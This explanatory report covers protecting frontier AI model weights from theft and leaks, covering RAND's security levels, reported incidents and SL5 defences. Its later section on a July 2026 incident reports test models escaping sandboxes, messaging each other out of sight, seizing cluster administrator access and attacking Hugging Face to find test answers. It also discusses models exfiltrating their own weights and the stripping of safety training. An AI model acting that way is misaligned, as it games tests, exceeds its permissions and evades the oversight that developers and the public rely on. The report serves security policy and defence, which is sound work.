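# Public Funding to Protect Frontier AI Model Weights from Theft and Accidental Release

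## What are model weights, and how can they get out?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Developers store them as files, and anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the leading edge of capability. Its weights are expensive to produce, and some of the model's abilities could help people attack computer systems or misuse biotechnology. Private companies hold and guard most of these files. Whether governments should pay for part of that protection is a newer question.

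A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by large tables of weights through many layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Before training, the weights are more or less random. Training runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts every weight so that the correct next token becomes a little more probable each time. Everything the model has learned is stored in those tables. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) called them "massive matrices" and noted that most were in data centres, but some were still on researchers' own laptops.

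### Costly to make, cheap to copy

Most of the vocabulary of the subject comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, asked what it would take to keep these files from theft. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Running a trained model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. Three words make about four tokens, so a million words came to less than $7. (RAND's own text has $0.0065 per word, evidently a slip for per thousand words.)

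Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, the equivalent of thousands of specialised chips working for a year, in addition to the data and the research behind it. Running the model takes one pass through the weights for each new token. A thief who copies the weights skips the expensive training entirely, but still needs hardware to run the model on. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the files.

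The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, but they are easy to copy. A terabyte crosses a ten-gigabit-per-second link in under fifteen minutes. Still, a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of a document, and weights are a single identifiable thing in a known place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the techniques behind a model are much harder to contain, because they live in code, messages and people's heads and can be passed on in conversation. But a stolen technique helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a model, while stolen weights provide what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "immediate, deployable capability".

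### Why nobody can recall a copy

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for a long time. By then the thief may have made more copies, which the owner can't reliably find or delete.

Most customers use a frontier model through an interface on the developer's servers, where the developer can log requests, block dangerous ones, close an abuser's account, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. The developer loses these controls when someone runs a copy elsewhere, because they all run on the developer's machines.

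A copy of the weights includes one safeguard, the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. But whoever holds the weights can undo it with further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several experiments of this kind. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did similar damage with about a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless additional training data weakens the refusals. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer sold to customers, so the weakness also affects models whose weights are unpublished. A developer can shut down such a service, but it can't stop someone from retraining a copy of the weights.

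These results are from older models, and researchers have since looked for ways to make weights resist tampering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers have begun to use such techniques. OpenAI reported that its openly released gpt-oss models stayed below its thresholds for high capability even after deliberate malicious retraining. That is reassuring about what those models could do after tampering, but it doesn't show that they would still refuse harmful requests. Other researchers have shown that retraining on harmful examples still disables safeguards, and nobody has a reliable test of how well the new techniques would withstand a real attacker. A stolen frontier model may well be more dangerous after tampering than a published one, because a developer who expects to control access has less reason to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model.

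### The ways out

Theft by outsiders is the most familiar route. Attackers may use a flaw in software that the company has not updated, or a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. They may also trick an employee into giving up a password, or compromise a supplier whose code or equipment the company trusts. Some tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. Intelligence services can use more expensive methods, such as picking up the faint electromagnetic signals that computers emit or reaching machines with no network connection.

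An insider threat is harm done by someone with legitimate access, whether they act willingly or are bribed, coerced or deceived. The methods RAND lists include bribery, extortion and placing a recruit in a job at the company. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk but disagreed sharply about the remedy. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. An outsider using a stolen login looks much like an employee, so a defence against one often catches the other.

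A developer can release weights by accident if someone sets the wrong permissions on a storage system, or makes a second copy for convenience and forgets to protect it. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The same sort of mistake could expose weights. Developers may also deliberately let a partner run the model on the partner's own premises, or give the weights to outside testers. The model's secrecy then depends on people the developer does not supervise. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, involving Meta and Mistral.

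Finally, a model might copy itself out without permission, a route that RAND's 2024 list of attack methods does not cover. Developers increasingly use their models as programmers and research assistants inside their own networks. A model with enough access there could in principle send its weights to an outside machine, either because its goals differ from its developer's or because an attacker has manipulated it. The copy would also need somewhere to run. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by a cross-industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat models that may "exfiltrate themselves" as a distinct form of insider threat. (Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of the systems that hold it.) They expect the defences to overlap heavily with those against hostile states, and have not yet written measures specific to this threat. Thiergart doubted that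 containment could hold a greatly superhuman system indefinitely, but argued for it as a way to gain time.

Models have already escaped their test environments. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An escape like this is alarming, but it differs from self-copying because a model's weights can stay on the developer's servers while it acts on outside systems. In that case, the developer can still switch it off.

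### Open release and distillation

Some developers deliberately publish weights as open-weight models, which anyone may download. As with other copies of weights, the developer cannot recall them or monitor their use, and a determined user can remove the model's safety training. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern. Unlike a leak, open release is deliberate, so the developer has the chance to filter the training data, test the model first, and hold it back if the tests go badly. Outside researchers also gain a great deal from being able to study the model.

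Companies disagree about whether to release model weights openly. Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour open weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI prefer to keep frontier models closed, although OpenAI has published smaller ones. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the situation and act if capabilities grew. Funding security for closed models does not require settling this disagreement. As RAND observes, there is no point in guarding copies of a model that is already public, so security matters only for weights that a developer has chosen to keep private.

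Stealing a closed model's weights is less valuable when open models are nearly as capable. In 2025, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that gap still holds, a thief who took the weights of a leading closed model would gain roughly a year over someone who waited for a comparable open model.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. Someone sends a large number of questions to the model through its ordinary interface, collects the answers, and trains a second model on them. The second model has its own weights and can differ from the original in size and design. Senior US officials called the practice "stealing" in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model called Kimi K3. But Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*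 pointed out that nobody outside the company knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

The distinction matters for deciding what to fund, because securing the weights does nothing to stop distillation, which uses the answers the model gives to paying customers. The defences against distillation are limits on queries, checks on who the customers are, and detection of suspicious patterns of use. RAND still includes distillation among its attack methods, because its study covers the "mimicry" of weights as well as their theft. It also includes model extraction, in which the attacker tries to work out the actual weights from the model's responses.

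All of these routes can lead to proliferation, meaning that dangerous capability reaches more actors than anyone intended, but the extent varies. An intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so the capability reaches one more actor, though a formidable one. That copy could spread further if the service's own security fails. If the weights are posted on a public download site, anyone with the hardware can run the model, including criminals and terrorists.

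### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How much protection is enough depends on who is trying to get in. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, searched the literature, and catalogued 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising passwords and other credentials
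- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten backup.

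RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by their skill, staff, money and time. The experts scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each technique would be for each class. They judged eight of the 38 techniques probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that thinks only about criminals could overlook them. RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. A protective measure generally first appears at the lowest level whose matching attacker could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

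| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying known tricks on many targets at once |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money but starts with access | A well-known criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee |
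| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency running one of its many routine operations |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A leading state making one laboratory's weights a national priority |

The last step, from OC4 to OC5, is by far the largest in absolute numbers. The staff grows from 100 to 1,000 and the budget from $10 million to $1 billion. RAND also assumes that the OC5 team has expertise years ahead of anything publicly known, and access and infrastructure that its government has built up over decades. Even OC4 operations are a frequent danger, because the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 a year. RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single attempt. If each attempt had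 a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeded would be 64 per cent.

RAND words its claims more cautiously at the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. The most extreme views were that SL3 measures would already stop everyone and that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

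The upper security levels are based on informed judgement rather than measurement, partly because the best attacks rarely become public. The scale also doesn't specify which level a particular model needs. Even so, it has become the field's common standard. Thiergart and colleagues take their definition of the SL5 attacker directly from it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse its five attacker classes for protecting research secrets.

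## How well are frontier weights protected today, and what has been lost?

No one outside the leading AI companies knows exactly how well they protect their weights. The public evidence consists of the companies' promises and incident reports, estimates from a few well-connected outsiders, and occasional findings by journalists and hackers. It suggests that in 2025 most leading developers could keep out a lone professional hacker but were still building defences against organised criminals and insiders. They probably could not have stopped an intelligence service that made their weights a priority. Very few leaks or thefts of weights have become public. Break-ins that took something other than weights are more common, and several happened in 2026.

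### What the developers promise

Developers make many of their public promises about weights in safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company will take once a model reaches a given level of capability. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, criticised two of these frameworks in a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection, too little to stop a crime syndicate or an insider, for a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI had a comparable threshold for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely, but Nevo found that it had committed to no concrete security measures at that point.

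The complaint about OpenAI is now partly out of date. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating obliges OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Safeguards during development matter because the weights can be stolen from the first day of training.

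SiliconANGLE reported in August that OpenAI's plan to keep hackers from stealing Astra particularly emphasized encrypting the weights. A copied file that is encrypted is useless without the key. But chips ordinarily need readable weights to run the model, so security depends heavily on who can access the key or the running machine.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists stricter rules for the company's research systems. OpenAI now runs untrusted code in more isolated environments and has removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It has also cut back standing privileges, which are access rights that staff and programs hold permanently, even when they don't need them. It designed its networks so that compromising one program should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. The strictest version of these rules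 applies to Astra and other cyber-related work. Most of the rules are meant to contain models, but blocking a route out of the network also hinders a thief trying to send files through it.

OpenAI has been vaguer about the weights themselves. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises further controls on access to them but gives no details. Neither it nor the post on pacing names a security level or the class of attacker that OpenAI's measures should stop, so an outsider can't place them on RAND's scale. The measures also respond to cyber capability and a containment failure, and don't address Nevo's point about biological and chemical weapons.

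After the July incident, OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to validate its account of events, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the models' behaviour. That is more outside scrutiny than companies usually invite, but examining one incident is a much narrower task than testing whether a skilled attacker could get the weights.

### Outside estimates

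The most specific public estimate comes from a talk Thiergart gave in May 2025. She thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures, while others still seemed to be at "a much lower security point". Thiergart co-leads the roughly 40-person task force behind the draft SL5 standard, so she is better placed to judge than most. But she stressed that nobody states these levels publicly, and she did not say which company was at which level.

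Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, reached a harsher verdict in a report of April 2025. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, attributed the report's unusual inside access to a probable relationship with the federal government. He relayed several of its findings:

- Attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre.
- Chinese-made parts created opportunities for hidden access and sabotage, and the industry had no alternative suppliers for some of them.
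- Hackers could reconstruct the architecture of a small AI model from nothing but the power consumption of the hardware running it.
- Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important intellectual property, including weights.

Only the last of these is a claim about lost weights. Paralysing a data centre is sabotage and gives the attacker no weights. Working out a small model's architecture is useful, but the attacker would still need the weights, and the method might not work on a much larger system. The claim about Chinese access would be very serious if true, but Arnold presented it as a probability and described no particular theft.

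Other specialists are just as pessimistic about defending weights against states. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told a congressional hearing that the United States could not protect its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. Nevo wrote in his essay for IFP that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier system and also defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state.

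None of these judgements is an audit, which would need access to a company's systems, a written standard, and a tester free to publish an unflattering result. The estimates also aren't fully independent. Nevo helped write the scale that Thiergart uses, and everyone in this group wants more spending or stricter rules on security. They could still be right, and their agreement that SL5 is out of reach fits RAND's 2024 finding. The more specific claim, that a typical developer sat between SL2 and SL3, rests on one informed person's impression and is now well over a year old.

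### What OpenAI's staff described

The fullest account from inside a developer concerns OpenAI. In November 2026, Reuters interviewed five people familiar with the company's practices for a story that The Indian Express published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Staff had raised concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily.

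One problem was a single shared repository that held most of OpenAI's code. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged intruders, but an AI agent can now sift through it. Three of the people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the isolated environments in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems.

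OpenAI disputed part of this account. It told Reuters that the shared repository does not contain model weights, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. If that is right, the complaints are mainly about secrets other than weights. Those secrets still matter for weight theft, because an intruder who can read a company's code and internal discussions knows much better where the weights are and who can access them.

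OpenAI has reportedly both cut and expanded its security work. Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had laid off people from the team guarding proprietary information such as weights. OpenAI confirmed the change and said it was adjusting to a wider set of threats. In August 2026, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Will DePue, a researcher who had resigned that April, attributed the earlier neglect to competition so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". All of this evidence concerns one company, and much of it comes from anonymous sources. It does not show that OpenAI's security is worse than that of its rivals, whose employees may simply have talked less.

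### The two leaks of weights

The two leaks RAND had in mind in 2024 were fairly mundane. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, then said it was a compressed version of one of the company's older models, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

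In Mistral's case, and apparently in Meta's, the leak came from someone outside the company whom it had trusted with the files. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's own systems, so better data-centre security would have made no difference. The losses were less serious than the theft of a leading closed model would be today, because Meta had already chosen to share LLaMA widely and Mistral's model was old.

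### Break-ins that took something else

Later cases look more like espionage, but no one has reported that the intruders or insiders got weights. The details below come from The Indian Express.

| When | What happened | What the intruder or insider obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An outsider hacked into OpenAI | Details about GPT-4; OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to all staff |
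| Arrest in March 2024, conviction in January 2026 | A Google employee stole AI trade secrets on behalf of China | Thousands of pages of confidential information |
| July 2026 | Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts | Access to some internal systems, including the shared code repository |
| October 2026 | US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room | Unclear; the court filing also describes searches for executives' travel to Saudi Arabia |
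| October 2026 | Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, announced that it had hacked into Anthropic | Access to Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details |

In the Google case, an employee with ordinary access took a large amount of confidential material, which Thiergart described as more than 500 documents about chip design. This is the case most often cited as proof that AI companies lose their most valuable secrets, but the documents, though valuable, were not weights. It is better evidence of the risk from insiders, and a similar employee with access to weights could do far more damage.

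The charges against the OpenAI engineer, which are unproven, allege that he tried to eavesdrop on executives. Prosecutors say he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. Discussions of who might steal American AI focus almost entirely on China and rarely mention Saudi Arabia.

Anthropic and Cathedral Systems have described the October break-in differently. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts and basic user account records. In his newsletter *AI #192*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz apparently discussed the same intrusion and called it the scariest hack of the period. He wrote that the intruders got in through flaws in other companies' products, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work on Slack. A developer with well-guarded servers may still discuss its models on a service that another company maintains.

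Anthropic warned investors of all these routes when it filed to go public in October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company said that states might seek its proprietary data, including information about its models, that spies might get jobs there under false identities, and that outsiders might pressure its employees. Companies going public routinely list every risk their lawyers can identify, so the filing isn't evidence that Anthropic has suffered such a loss.

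### Why silence is weak evidence

There is little public evidence of weight theft, which is surprising if states can steal weights and have strong reasons to. In early October 2026, Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story, that few thefts of weights by malicious actors are known. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases in which Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek distilled their models.

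How much reassurance this offers depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a foreign service has stolen a particular model, and that such a theft would come to light one time in five. After hearing nothing, the observer should lower the estimate only to about 44 per cent. If the concern is instead that someone has posted the weights on the open internet, where the public would learn of it nineteen times in twenty, the same silence should lower the estimate from 50 per cent to about 5. These figures are only illustrative, but the difference is real, because a public leak of a leading closed model would soon become known and a secret theft by a state might not.

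Developers may also have reasons to keep quiet about a theft they do discover. Disclosing it could lead to lawsuits and new rules, and could upset investors while OpenAI and Anthropic are planning very large share sales. But a company that hid a theft from investors would take a serious legal risk, and people who knew might talk to a reporter, as OpenAI's staff did.

The reported distillation campaigns are some evidence that the commercial developers running them lack their rivals' weights, since a company that already had a rival's weights would have less need to send its model huge numbers of questions. They are very little evidence about whether those developers' government has the weights. An intelligence service might hold a stolen model for its own use and never tell the country's commercial developers, who would go on distilling.

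Congress doesn't seem to know the answer either. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote on 30 September 2026 to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Alper reported that he had asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for an account of their defences. He wrote that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a click. The companies did not immediately comment when Reuters asked. Full answers would be better evidence than anything now public, although they could only cover attempts the companies had noticed.

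Republicans have asked similar questions. Senators Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage, insiders and breaches involving model information, according to Traders Union's *Senate Judiciary leaders press AI companies to tighten safeguards against Chinese espionage*.

### When models got out of their test environments

The best-documented escape is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access. The models could still reach one shared service, which they needed to install software. They exploited flaws in that service to get onto the internet and pass messages to one another. They searched for answers to their test questions, and eventually attacked Hugging Face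 to find them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

OpenAI reported no theft of weights, but it said that between 13 and 19 July the models used a series of exploits to gain full administrator access to a research cluster in its own network and reached credentials for its cloud systems. The cluster supported the virtual machines used in testing, and OpenAI did not say that it held weights. An intruder with administrator rights and a set of credentials has still done much of the work needed to steal weights. OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

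Some of the models also copied private test material from Hugging Face, without permission, into a public dataset on the same platform. They were trying to pass a test, not to copy out a full set of weights, which would be much harder. The investigation found that many already had the right answer and kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grader would require more.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the security team rebuilt the shared service after an outage and allowed testing to resume, because the people in charge did not know about the models' message board. The models regained internet access on the day of the rebuild. An alert finally exposed them on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first forbidden connection. In that time, a patient human thief could steal a large amount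 of weight data by moving it out in small pieces.

OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Both findings come from OpenAI itself, which by then knew what had gone wrong. If they are roughly right, much of the failure happened because OpenAI did not use defences it already had. The flaws in the shared service are harder to dismiss, because nobody had known about them and OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand.

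Using those defences everywhere costs money. In its post on pacing, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20 per cent to the computing being monitored. The company also paused some of its training for two weeks while it tightened its systems.

Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported, and Alper says Google has seen similar behaviour. Outsiders can use the same abilities against the developers. The three Hacktron researchers who got into OpenAI's systems in July used an Anthropic model to help them.

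## Which defences can be built with known technology?

Protecting weights mostly requires ordinary security engineering, applied more strictly than companies usually apply it. A developer can delete stray copies, cut network access to the weights and check on its staff with existing technology. These measures cost money and slow research, but they would probably stop most criminals and insiders and make routine espionage much harder. A top-priority operation by an intelligence service might still succeed, and some of the measures that would hinder it take years to put in place.

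### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND's lower security levels begin with knowing where every copy of the weights is. At SL2, a developer keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them, puts the keys in a separate management system and tracks copies across its network. At SL3, it moves the weights into a central store on dedicated machines. Most other defences depend on knowing where the copies are, because a company can't guard one it has forgotten about on someone's laptop.

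The next step is to reduce the number of people who can copy the files. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut access, but most people who work with a model never need the files themselves. They want to run the model, train it a little further or measure what happens inside it. A small, carefully checked program can do each of these jobs on request and return only the result. This hardened interface lets hundreds of people use a model that only a handful can copy. RAND thinks this would ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. Someone has to build and maintain the interface, though, and a researcher with an unusual experiment may have to wait until it supports the work.

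RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stops nine attacks in ten and the layers fail independently, two layers let through one attack in a hundred and four let through one in ten thousand. Real layers rarely fail independently, because one stolen administrator account may open several of them. Adding layers helps much less if they all rely on the same login system.

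Insider-threat programmes first appear at SL3. SL2 leaves insiders out, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. A good programme combines computer monitoring with what managers, personnel staff and lawyers know, so that someone may notice when an employee in a bitter dispute with the company starts opening files unrelated to his job. Developers can also plant honeypots, which are decoy files or systems that no honest employee has reason to touch. Monitoring hardly slows research, but it intrudes on privacy and can damage trust. Because of state privacy laws, Thiergart and colleagues also doubt how much of it is feasible in Illinois and in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters.

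Outside red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can test whether these defences work. Developers often hire them for short, limited exercises. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite external team with substantial funding, access to designs and code, and permission to act as a malicious employee. At SL4, the testers also try to extract weights, both by hand and with automated tools. They need experience dealing with intelligence agencies because they can only imitate attackers whose methods they know.

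Red-teaming looks like good value because it finds faults without changing how researchers work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists to rank possible AI security projects. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and two of his co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming. The paper discloses this and went through independent review, but the ranking would be more convincing if it came from people with no financial interest in the results.

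Several of these steps also prevent accidental release:

- Tracking copies can catch a forgotten backup before anyone else finds it.
- Encryption protects a file with the wrong permissions, unless the key is exposed too.
- A hardened interface leaves most staff with no file to misplace.
- Automatic checks on system settings, which RAND also recommends, can catch the kind of mistake that exposed Anthropic's internal documents in March 2026.

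Red teams can also find such mistakes. Insider-threat programmes help less, since they mainly look for suspicious behaviour and a careless employee may not show any. Meta and Mistral might have avoided their leaks by letting outsiders use the models through an interface instead of giving them the files.

### The task force and its draft standard

The most detailed public plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 and linked to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a technical standard and a roadmap among its main products. By March 2026 the task force had about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and people from data-centre companies. The draft standard acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's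 head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though this doesn't mean they endorse everything in it.

The task force does not expect developers to adopt SL5 immediately, but it wants the buildings, equipment and procedures to be ready so that a developer can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

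Version 0.1 of the standard, published in March 2026, is apparently still current. It supplements an existing US government catalogue of security controls and concentrates on requirements that a company must plan years ahead. It covers only training, studying and using models inside the company, and leaves out the harder problem of serving the public from an SL5 system. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, for which internal use might be worth more than selling access.

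The draft does not estimate how much research time its rules would use up. The losses described below follow from the rules themselves, but nobody has published a measurement of them.

### The disconnected network

The outermost defence is an air gap, which means the network for SL5 work has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. A remote attacker can't log in with a stolen password, and an employee can't expose the weights to the public by choosing the wrong setting. An air gap would also have closed the route that OpenAI's models took to the internet in July 2026.

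RAND's list of attacks includes digital access to air-gapped networks, and anything people bring across the gap can carry an attack. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require all outside data to wait in a separate staging area. Software screens it for content designed to corrupt a model or compromise the machines, and people review anything the software flags. Nobody yet knows how to do this screening reliably against a skilled attacker.

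The air gap would slow researchers' daily work. They could no longer use a new software package or dataset immediately, and they would need a separate machine to look something up online. A developer could reduce the delay by keeping a large stock of approved software inside the network, but people who depend on the latest outside tools would still lose time.

The network can include several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and a distant data centre, joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a hidden flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would keep a leading state out of a long-distance connection.

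### Weight enclaves and signed code

The disconnected network contains weight enclaves, small isolated areas that are the only places where anyone may use the weights, whether to train the model, run it or examine its internal workings. Other systems send requests to an enclave and receive answers, so an intruder who takes over the wider network would still have to break into an enclave to reach the weights. Administrator rights on a research cluster outside the enclave, like those OpenAI's models gained in July, would not by themselves give access to weights.

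Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Large transfers between them must travel on encrypted physical drives. This seriously restricts any developer that wants to spread one training run across several data centres, because the machines normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that training could exchange updates by physical media once a day, but they admit that distributed training may prove infeasible under the rule. For a company that has already built computing capacity in several places, the restriction could cost more than the locks and guards.

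An enclave runs only programs that reviewers have tested and cryptographically signed, and it will not run a program altered since approval. An attacker who gets in therefore cannot simply run their own program to collect the weights. They might still combine approved operations in a sequence that leaks data, and preventing this depends partly on chips and methods still in development.

The rule also bans interactive coding, in which a researcher runs a few lines, looks at the result and immediately tries something else. This would most affect people who study a model's internal workings, including many safety researchers, because their experiments need direct access to the weights. A change that now takes seconds would first have to be tested and signed. People who need only the model's answers would be affected much less. On the wider network, people and AI models can still write and run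 unreviewed code in confined environments, and can ask the model in the enclave for help through its interface.

### A cap on outgoing data

An attacker who gets through all of this still has to get the file out. The draft calls for hardware that limits how much data can leave an enclave each second. Even an undetected attacker who controls the computers inside could send the weights out no faster than that limit allows. The limit also slows an accidental upload, which gives someone time to stop it. Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to choose a limit that suits the size of its models.

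A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. Through a cap of one megabit per second, it would take

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 185 days. If a thief can shrink the file tenfold first, 185 days falls to about 18.

One megabit per second is a tight limit for most modern computing, but it can carry roughly 20,000 English words a second as plain text. A research programme that mainly needs written answers could work within this limit. Images, audio and detailed measurements of the model's internal activity would use up the allowance far more quickly. The draft suggests processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need. For example, the system could remove a model's long written reasoning and send only the final answer.

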